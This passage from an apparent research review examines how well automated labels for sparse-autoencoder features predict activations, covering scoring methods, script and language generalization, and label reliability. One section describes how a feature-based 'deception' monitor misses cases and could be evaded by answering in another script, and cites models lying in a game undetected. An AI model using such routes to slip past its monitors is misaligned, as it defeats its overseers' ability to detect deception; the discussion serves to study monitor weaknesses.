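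Han and colleagues show what testing adds by comparing GPT-5's ordinary labels with those it produced using SAGE, a method that starts with four hypotheses about a feature, writes texts to test them, and revises or rejects each one according to the activations. On layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.28 to 0.56. Its labels predicted activations on held-out text only slightly better than the ordinary ones (0.67 versus 0.64), perhaps because that text contained few near misses. The exact figures are uncertain because the study tested only ten features per layer.

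Some of the revised labels are long because they include what the tests ruled out. For a feature that Neuronpedia associated with multithreading, the new label lists locking commands in Python, C++ and Java, and excludes ordinary uses of the word "lock". This exception is worth keeping because it lets a reader predict that the feature won't activate on a sentence about locking a door.

### What the reward favors

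The training reward depends only on the best of four texts. If one label's texts give activations of 0, 0, 0 and 100, and another's give 80 four times, the first label gets the higher reward, although the second is far more reliable. Generative accuracy is stricter, because with a stored maximum of 100, only a quarter of the first label's texts would succeed, compared with all of the second's.

A label that lists trigger words can do well on both measures. If it names five terms and only one matters, the language model will probably put all five into its texts, and the feature will fire. A label that is too narrow can also score perfectly, as "bullring" probably would for unit 106 in a test with generated pictures. Generative accuracy in effect estimates recall for strong activations, not precision.

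He and colleagues found signs of this problem when they increased the number of candidate labels per feature from two to six to ten. Generative accuracy rose, but a score for how well the label matches what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature fell. They suggest that selecting for high activations narrows the labels' meaning, and they describe this as a tradeoff.

They also point out that the texts for both new labels exceeded the stored maximum, which was 80.59 for the Dart feature and 2.97 for the "Hates" feature. They take this as strong support for the labels, but it is also a reason to distrust the threshold for success, which is half the stored maximum. For the "Hates" feature, that is about 1.5, an eighth of what the film titles produced, so a fairly weak activation could count as a success.

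A test with people gives better evidence that the labels are useful. Three annotators read a label and two texts on similar subjects, then guessed which text strongly activated the feature and which didn't activate it at all. Out of 50 features, they were right on average for 43.67 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's and 31.00 with the default labels, compared with 25 expected from random guessing. The new labels help people predict a feature's response, but a list of the right trigger words would help in the same way.

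Specific labels also make it easier to tell features apart, which was difficult with McCann's 101 features for "plural nouns". He and colleagues took 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B, found the 10 per cent of pairs with the least similar directions, and counted how many of those pairs were in the top 10 per cent for label similarity. The share should be 10 per cent if labels are unrelated to directions. It was 15.92 per cent for the default labels, which is worse than chance, and 3.74 per cent for SAEExplainer's. An arbitrary list of words could also lower the share, because few other features would have the same list.

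Someone could test whether the Dart label names what its examples share by having a language model write Dart code that avoids every other term in the label. If the feature still fires, "Dart code" is an abstraction and the other terms are only examples. If it doesn't, "Dart code" is too broad as well.

### A structured language for labels

"Words about color" could mean the word "color" itself or words such as "red" and "blue". Boggust and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by having the labeller write a pattern with three kinds of building block:

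- `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches its other forms, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches related words, such as "red" and "blue".

The labeller can put blocks in sequence, offer alternatives or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches any time followed by "p.m.". For the "Hates" feature, the labeller would have to choose between one exact word and a whole class of verbs, but could still choose incorrectly.

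The patterns had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for ordinary sentences produced with two standard prompts. The patterns were also more consistent. When the labeller described a feature several times from different examples, it produced identical patterns 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 12.2 per cent for sentences from the two prompts.

The results of Boggust and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the patterns are as accurate as sentences. Texts written from the patterns activated features about as well as texts written from the longer sentences. But when a language model had to match descriptions to existing texts, the longer sentences usually did better. This would happen if some patterns were too narrow, because texts written from a narrow pattern would still activate the feature, but the pattern would not fit other texts that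 activate it.

The patterns didn't make labels harder to read in a study with 24 AI experts. Participants read a description, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. They distinguished activating phrases from near misses at least as well with patterns as with sentences on 9 of 12 features. One of the sentences said that "expected to" often indicates anticipation, which misled a participant into writing a near miss that strongly activated the feature. The pattern for that feature specified only the words. But the researchers had chosen features with accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study provides little evidence about features that are hard to describe.

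Sometimes a pattern was too short. For a feature that responds to days of the week within sentences, `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The pattern `[:field musician:]` wrongly suggests that "guitarist" should activate a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. For features that respond to many unrelated things, the labeller sometimes produced a long string of alternatives that nobody could summarize. Such a pattern makes it clear that no general term fits the feature, but it is no easier to use than the examples.

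### Several descriptions for one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* deals with mixed units by giving each one five descriptions. It collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes each group from its 20 strongest texts. An earlier study had called one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, which no ordinary short label covers together.

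The researchers scored descriptions by adapting CoSy, the test with generated pictures, to use texts that a language model writes to fit each description. A score of 0.5 again means no better than chance. The single descriptions below come from earlier methods.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
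| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single one because any of the five might score well by luck. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, and the average was 0.52. The 0.85 is therefore a real improvement, but over a baseline of 0.65 rather than 0.5. For SAE features, five descriptions gave no improvement. PRISM selects texts by their average activation over 512 tokens, which may work badly for features that fire on only a few tokens.

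Five descriptions also take longer to read than one, and nobody tested whether they help people predict a unit's response. One of the researchers labelled the groups for six units without seeing PRISM's descriptions and wrote shorter labels than the language model did. For one neuron, the language model mentioned units of time in its descriptions of almost every group, and the researcher labelled the same groups "time measurements". When the descriptions agree this closely, a single general label is worth testing.

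## Labels that fail on other wordings, languages and scripts

A label describes only the texts that someone ran through the model, and these often come from a single source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the source matters. BERT, an early language model from Google, can represent a whole sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran four collections of sentences through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each that activated a given neuron most strongly.

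The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on a particular date, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. The labels "song titles", "dated events" and "taking something out" each fit one collection, but none would help a reader predict the top sentences in the other two.

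Two people checked each set of ten sentences for a common pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The same two people also both found a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random mixtures of neurons. There is no reason to expect a random mixture to stand for a concept, so a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit tracks that pattern.

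Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and the four collections in separate regions. The ten sentences in a collection that activate a neuron most strongly therefore tend to be close together, so they resemble one another regardless of the neuron. They also looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. About 27 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend in any one collection, but only 1.9 per cent did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons track something general.

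### One language in two scripts

Switching from Quora to novels changes the topic, style and vocabulary at once, so it can't show which of these a unit depends on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) changes only the script, using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one into the other by fixed rules, so "Beograd" becomes "Београд". The language, wording and meaning stay the same, but a language model receives completely different tokens. If a feature for political leaders fires on one version and not the other, the difference must come from the script.

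Most languages don't allow such a clean comparison. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and studied the units that respond mainly to one language. The original and converted texts activated almost entirely different sets of these units. But Karne points out that models rarely see automatically converted text, so its unfamiliarity could explain the result. Units that respond to a particular language are also the most likely to depend on its script, whereas there is no obvious reason for a unit for political leaders to do so.

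Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of news, educational and travel texts with professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, in Russian, and in Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased them, and native speakers corrected the paraphrases that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, including 29 per cent of the Serbian ones. Karne then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each text, in every layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which roughly 10 to 20 were active at a time.

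The overlap between two texts is the intersection over union (IoU) of their sets of active features. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which share a meaning but differ in language, script and wording, had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap for paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. If each text activated 20 features, the averages would correspond to about 11 shared features for a paraphrase pair and 5 for an unrelated pair.

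Changing one thing at a time had smaller effects. The overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the English wording changed and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier study with 30 sentences, found an overlap of 0.58 between the two scripts, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.65 in the largest.

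Many features therefore respond to something that translation preserves, and it is reasonable to label them with a meaning. But these figures describe whole sets of features, so they don't show someone reading a single label whether that feature is one of them.

### "Political leaders" and "Olympic athletes"

To test single features, Karne chose ones that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and so had already shown some independence from language. Karne then looked up each feature's label, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Neuronpedia and used another language model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. In layer 53, this left 1,392 feature-sentence pairs, involving 555 features. A pair counts as a miss if the feature is inactive on another version of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of misses in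 the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 53, the features missed 7.3 per cent of the English paraphrases, 25.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6 per cent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The miss rates for the two scripts were nearly equal in layer 16, and the gap grew with depth. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-1B showed the same pattern. In the last layer tested of the 1B model, the features missed 5.9 per cent of English paraphrases and 58.2 per cent of Cyrillic sentences.

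Feature 3041 in layer 53 has the label "political leaders". It fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence in which a leader named Hu encourages developing countries to avoid "the old path", but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Feature 4327 in layer 40, "Olympic athletes", fails in the same way on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier. By contrast, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" responds to the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not the Latin one.

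The label "political leaders" fits the sentence about Hu, so anyone relying on it would expect the feature to activate whichever alphabet the sentence is written in. "Olympic athletes" fits the sentence about a visually impaired skier less clearly, because the skier is more likely to have competed in the Paralympics. If the label doesn't quite describe the sentence, the feature's failure to activate on the Cyrillic version isn't clear evidence against the label.

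### What a miss is evidence of

Karne's count compares a feature's activity on different versions of a sentence, whether or not the sentence contains the labelled concept. Karne checked for the concept by hand in 60 misses. In 92 per cent of cases the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, so the labelling wasn't simply careless. But the concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42 per cent. One person made these judgments, knowing which script the feature had missed.

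In the other 25 of the 60 cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions although the concept was absent, so something the label doesn't mention must have activated it. A reader with only the label would have correctly predicted that the feature wouldn't fire on the Serbian version, but would have wrongly predicted the same for the English one.

The hand check makes it uncertain how often a feature misses a concept that is present. Suppose 58 per cent of the Cyrillic sentences missed by the features in layer 53 contained the concept. If 58 per cent of the Cyrillic sentences on which the features fired also contained it, the features would still miss 34.6 per cent of the sentences with the concept. If all the sentences on which they fired contained it, they would miss about 23 per cent. Karne didn't check those sentences, so the data can't narrow this range.

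The choice of features also makes English and Russian look better than Serbian. Every feature had to fire on an English original and a Russian paraphrase, and the English paraphrase and Russian original only reword those. Karne therefore treats the difference between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is safer because the selection used neither Serbian version. It used English text in Latin script and Russian text in Cyrillic, and Russian is closely related to Serbian, so the selection had no obvious bias against Serbian Cyrillic.

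Reading features only at the last token is a more serious limitation. That token is usually a full stop, so the "political leaders" feature must still be active there to be counted. If it fired on Hu's name in Cyrillic but was inactive by the full stop, it would count as a miss, although a monitor that checked every token would have caught it. Serbian sentences also give a feature more tokens over which to fade, averaging 40 in Latin script and 45 in Cyrillic, compared with 26 in English. Karne found that the difference in length accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but didn't repeat this check for the misses.

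A miss can also occur when the feature's response has only weakened, because each feature in these SAEs has a threshold below which its activation becomes zero. In layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a response about 40 per cent weaker would have registered as zero.

Several explanations for the gap between the scripts don't fit the results. A poor labeller can't be the cause, because the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses in layer 53 was 1.35 with Claude's labels and 1.36 with labels from a weaker Gemini model. The ratio was also similar when Karne kept all the features, including those with labels about spelling. Serbian paraphrases gave nearly the same miss rates as the Serbian originals, and Cyrillic had a higher miss rate than Latin for every topic.

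Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most often. English makes up 40 to 45 per cent of a large archive of web pages, Russian 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian less than 0.3 per cent. By one estimate, about 70 per cent of Serbian text is in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, but so would many other measures that depend on how well a model handles a language. Varying the amount of Cyrillic in the training text would test Karne's suggestion directly.

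The remaining explanation is that some labels leave out part of what activates the feature, while others name the right concept but overstate the range of texts in which the feature responds to it. This second kind of gap may be in the SAE rather than the model, because another feature could activate instead, as happens in feature absorption. Karne mentions a more general feature as one possibility but didn't look for it. Testing an English-trained linear probe for political leaders on the Cyrillic sentences could help show whether the gap is in the SAE or the model.

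Adding "except in Cyrillic" to the label would not make it accurate, since the features still fired on about two thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. Layer 53 has only about 2.5 sentences per feature, too few to tell whether some features never fire on Cyrillic or most features occasionally fail to fire on it. A short exception would work for features that never fire on Cyrillic, but labels for the rest would need a miss rate for each script.

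### New texts that resemble a feature's examples

A feature can also miss cases within English, even when the new text closely resembles its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They measured this form of recall without using a label. A label that is too broad, such as "web development" for a feature about Dart code, would make even a reliable feature appear to miss many cases.

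Tian and colleagues collected 15 short excerpts that activated each feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts that kept whatever the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of ten such texts that activate it. For a feature about watermelons, the new texts might mention a sorbet recipe or a watermelon-eating contest. In early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the model writing them also received an automatically generated label. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general.

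The method depends on the new texts being similar to a feature's examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare the two without knowing where each text came from. The test used features with high interpretability scores and included 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature. Raters called 79 per cent of these "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 real activating texts. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. In most of these cases, a person reading the feature's examples would have expected the text to activate it.

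Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, and 1,347 of them had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6 per cent) did not, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Chance doesn't explain the 82, because if every feature had an 87 per cent probability of firing on each text, only about seven of the 1,347 would have fired on half or fewer.

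The exact numbers should be treated with caution. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to provide 15 examples and those that often stopped firing on shortened excerpts, which probably favors simple features. On the other hand, some generated texts began almost immediately with the word that should have activated the feature, which gave the model little context. This may explain three of the eight highly interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero.

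### Why wider SAEs have less sensitive features

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. The share of texts on which the average feature failed to fire therefore roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell as the number of features grew in seven other groups of SAEs with different designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. The trend remained after adjusting for how often features fire.

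Tian and colleagues measured this fall but didn't establish its cause. Absorption is a plausible cause, since it tends to get worse in wider SAEs. If a feature's examples all start with S, the writing model will sometimes use a word that a more specific feature has absorbed.

Feature splitting could also lower sensitivity, but only when the examples don't show what separates the new features. Ten features in GPT-2 small, for instance, divided one attribute without any evident theme. New texts written from one such feature's examples would often belong to a neighboring feature. Of the two features for the letter L, the capital one would keep its high sensitivity, because its examples all show capitals and the writing model would copy them.

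Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, propose another cause for Top-k SAEs. On GPT-2, they separately varied width and k, the number of features kept, and measured sensitivity by testing whether features stayed active when a text was reworded. For features active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.65 at k = 32 to 0.50 at k = 128, but hardly changed with width. With a larger k, more features have nearly equal scores around the cutoff, so a small change in wording can change which ones are kept. One feature ranked last of the 128 kept, then fell to 155th after a paraphrase and became inactive.

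This explanation conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity generally rose when more features were active. However, the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues looked for a response to individual tokens, while Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence before applying the SAE. Huang and colleagues also compared widths only up to about 12,000 features on GPT-2. When they made an SAE for Gemma-2-9B four times wider and kept k at 64, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. A crowded cutoff may therefore explain some missed paraphrases, but it hasn't been shown to explain why sensitivity falls with width.

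### Monitoring with a feature labelled "deception"

These gaps matter most when someone treats a feature's inactivity as evidence. Goel, Kauvar and Turner note in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that researchers study which features activate over transcripts of interest, which relies on a clear sense of what each feature represents. For example, a company might check a model's messages with a feature labelled "deception" and assume a message is honest if the feature doesn't activate.

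Karne uses "deception" as an example of a label people might rely on, but didn't measure how often such a feature misses deception. If it behaved like the average feature in layer 53, it would miss about 73 of 1,000 deceptive messages in English and 346 of 1,000 in Serbian Cyrillic. If false alarms were rare, the feature's failure to fire would divide the odds that a message is deceptive by about 14 in English but by only about 3 in Cyrillic. The company would also see about 30 per cent fewer alarms in Cyrillic, and could wrongly conclude that the model is more honest in that script. These figures are optimistic in one respect, because Karne started with sentences on which the features already fired in English and Russian, but they could be too pessimistic for a monitor that reads every token.

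The sensitivity results suggest that checking the label against the feature's examples would not reveal the problem. Raters usually couldn't distinguish the texts that a feature missed from the ones that activated it. A feature might activate on every example of deception on its page but not on new ones that look just like them. Choosing a feature from a wider SAE because its label seems more precise could make such gaps more likely.

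Someone might also be able to avoid the monitor by asking the model to answer in another language or script. A company that tested the feature only in English would have no warning of this.

The label may also have a fault that better coverage of languages wouldn't fix. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a small, preliminary study, reports that most features with automatic labels about deception didn't activate while models lied in a game. One possible reason is that these features respond to texts about lies and betrayal, so a labeller calls them "deception", but they don't respond when the model itself is deceiving someone.

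Training a detector on examples with known answers avoids relying on a feature's label. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that linear probes detected harmful intent in new kinds of prompts better than methods based on SAEs. SAE features can still be useful as inputs to a probe. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that probes trained on SAE features from synthetic data found personal information in real data better than other methods did, and that they also did better in non-English settings. Such a probe can combine many features, so one feature's failure to respond to Cyrillic text matters less if another feature responds to it.

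## Whether scores and human review catch misleading labels

Few people who use a published label test it themselves. They usually rely on an automatic score or trust that someone has compared the label with the feature's examples. Both checks miss some mistakes, and the source of each check's test texts largely determines which ones it misses.

### How the scores work

Paulo and colleagues introduced several scores that require little enough compute to run on every feature of an SAE. In one of these, detection, a language model called the scorer receives the label and a mix of excerpts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The score is the scorer's accuracy, averaged over the activating and non-activating excerpts. In their comparisons, they used 100 of each and drew the activating ones evenly from ten levels of activation.

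Fuzzing marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer uses the label to judge whether these are the tokens that activate the feature. A label can score well if it names the right words but ignores their context. For example, "third-person verbs ending in -s" would probably get a good fuzzing score for the feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles, because "Hates" fits the label and most randomly marked words don't. Detection is more likely to reveal this mistake, since many excerpts that don't activate the feature also contain such verbs.

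Embedding scoring replaces the scorer with a small model that turns the label and each excerpt into vectors. The score is the probability that an activating excerpt is closer to the label than a non-activating one. This costs about $50 per 100,000 features, compared with $600 to $700 for detection or fuzzing. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.59 with detection scores and 0.32 with embedding scores.

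All three scores start from texts whose activations are already known. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called clarity that starts from the label instead. It works like CoSy, but with texts written by a language model instead of generated pictures. If A is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random text, clarity is |2A − 1|. It is 0 if the two sets of activations look alike and 1 if they don't overlap. Generative accuracy, the measure used for the Dart feature, is the same kind of test with a stricter threshold.

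### Which mistakes the scores forgive

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 excerpts out of a million, exactly those that contain Dart code. The label "programming code" is too broad and covers 20,000 excerpts, including all 1,000. The label "Dart code with the word Future" is too narrow and covers 200 of the 1,000. If the scorer applies each label perfectly, and the texts written from a label are typical of what it covers, the scores are as follows.

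| Label | IoU | Detection | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming code | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Dart code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dart code with the word Future | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With the broad label, the scorer accepts all 100 activating excerpts and wrongly accepts about 2 of the 100 non-activating ones, because only 19,000 of all 999,000 non-activating excerpts contain code. The detection score is therefore (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99. But only one in 20 texts written from the label is in Dart, so A is 0.525 if ties count as half, and clarity is 0.05. With the narrow label, the scorer accepts only 20 of the 100 activating excerpts, but every text written from the label activates the feature.

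Boggust and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which detection and fuzzing favor descriptions that are correct or slightly too broad, while clarity favors ones that are correct or slightly too narrow. Embedding scores probably give some credit to both the too-broad and the too-narrow label, because each is closer in meaning to Dart code than to a recipe.

The problem with broad labels gets worse as features become rarer. Suppose a unit fires on a share p of all inputs, and its label covers these and an equal number of others. The scorer then wrongly accepts p/(1 − p) of the non-firing inputs, so detection is

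1 − p/(2(1 − p)).

This score is 0.94 for a unit that fires on a tenth of all inputs and 0.9995 for one that fires on a thousandth, but the IoU is 0.50 for both.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of change to test 18 ways of scoring a label. They took the correct concept for a unit and either deleted half of its instances at random or added an equal number of random ones, then checked whether the score fell. Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve fell reliably in both tests. Correlation failed on samples made up half of the strongest examples and half of random ones, a mix often used to save money. Tests that generate new texts tend not to penalize narrow labels, whichever formula they use, because they count only the generated texts as instances of the concept.

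Puri and colleagues found a label that was too broad but still got some high scores. The label was "belt", for a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Most texts about belts did not activate the feature, so the label scored low on clarity. But it scored high on two measures based on existing texts. One of these, purity, measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly contain the labelled concept. A group of SAE features in the same model had this combination of scores.

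Some broad labels also score poorly on tests that use existing texts, however, as Puri and colleagues show with another feature. This can happen when the label fits many ordinary texts. If "programming code" fit a third of all non-activating excerpts, its detection score would drop from 0.99 to 0.83, and if all of them were code in languages other than Dart, it would drop to 0.50. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

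Using detection and clarity together would catch both wrong labels in the invented example but might still miss an arbitrary exception. The "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", but it fires on many other S words, and texts written from the label would almost certainly include some of them. An excerpt in which "short" was the only S word would reveal the exception, but a random sample might not include such an excerpt.

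### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

A 2023 audit found that a label can score high and still be far from accurate. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by simulation, in which GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on every token from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

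GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that each explanation covered and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. With the neuron as the classifier, average recall was 0.64, precision was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. The average F1 was zero when they paired neurons with random explanations. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

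The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas a simulation score of 0.8 mainly reflects a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the errors may therefore come from weak activations that the explanations were not meant to cover.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten texts, of which five activate the neuron strongly and five are random. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

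1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005.

So in about 99.5 per cent of cases, the test never includes the year that the label gets wrong.

They also point out that the wording of many explanations makes them hard to test. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" gives both a general label and a narrow one, so it is unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which makes their predictions similarly unclear.

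The audit's other half tested causal effects. For example, if some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests like this on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept. Replacing these neurons' values had about as much effect as replacing those of randomly chosen neurons, though the effect was somewhat larger for neurons explained as responding to numbers. Neurons chosen by how well their activations matched the relevant tokens had much larger effects, so some neurons did influence the answers. But these effects came from hundreds of neurons together, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

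These results concern neurons in a 2019 model and labels from an early version of the method, so they don't show how accurate labels for SAE features are today. But the sampling problem in the "2001" example still applies to any score that relies on a few strong examples and a few random ones.

### Scoring the same features again

A score can also change even though the feature stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. A value of 0 means a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the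 next, and estimates slightly below 0 mean roughly the same. Each cell gives the Pythia value first, then the Apertus value.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
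| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Most scores became inconsistent when different examples were drawn from the same collection. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who kept only the highest-scoring features would therefore be choosing largely at random. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, was the score most affected by rewording a label without changing its meaning.

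Some of the variation in scores between collections may arise because features are specialized. A feature for computer code could have an accurate label on GitHub and almost no examples on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, where specialization is a less likely explanation because both are general collections of text.

Averages were much steadier. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections. But the averages still aren't good for comparing SAE designs, because the differences between designs were small and often changed direction from one score to another. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent.

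van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer, one layer of each model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. They recommend scoring with several draws and reporting how well the results agree. Averaging several draws for each feature should also reduce the noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias towards broad labels, which affects every draw in the same way.

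### High scores on untrained networks

Even when a label is accurate and its score is reliable, the label may not name something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart in the smallest models.

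The high scores depended on the input. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the network had no way to match two occurrences of the same word. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance.

A random network receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and its later layers preserve some of that information. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word in a network that has learned nothing about language. A label that names the word would be accurate and would correctly predict the feature's response to new sentences containing it, but it would not be an abstraction over different words.

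To detect this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

−Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but features of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstraction, because eight unrelated tokens give the same value as eight names of fruit, and the control with random vectors had high entropy throughout.

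Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score needs to be compared with a random network's score before anyone treats it as evidence of learned concepts, though they don't conclude that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest. The entropy also roughly indicates how many of the well-scored labels merely name single words.

### "Sta" and "state"

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) added human review to the automatic process. Their tool helps experts sort SAE features by whether their labels are accurate and, if not, by what went wrong. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating examples, labels from three language models, and detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for each label.

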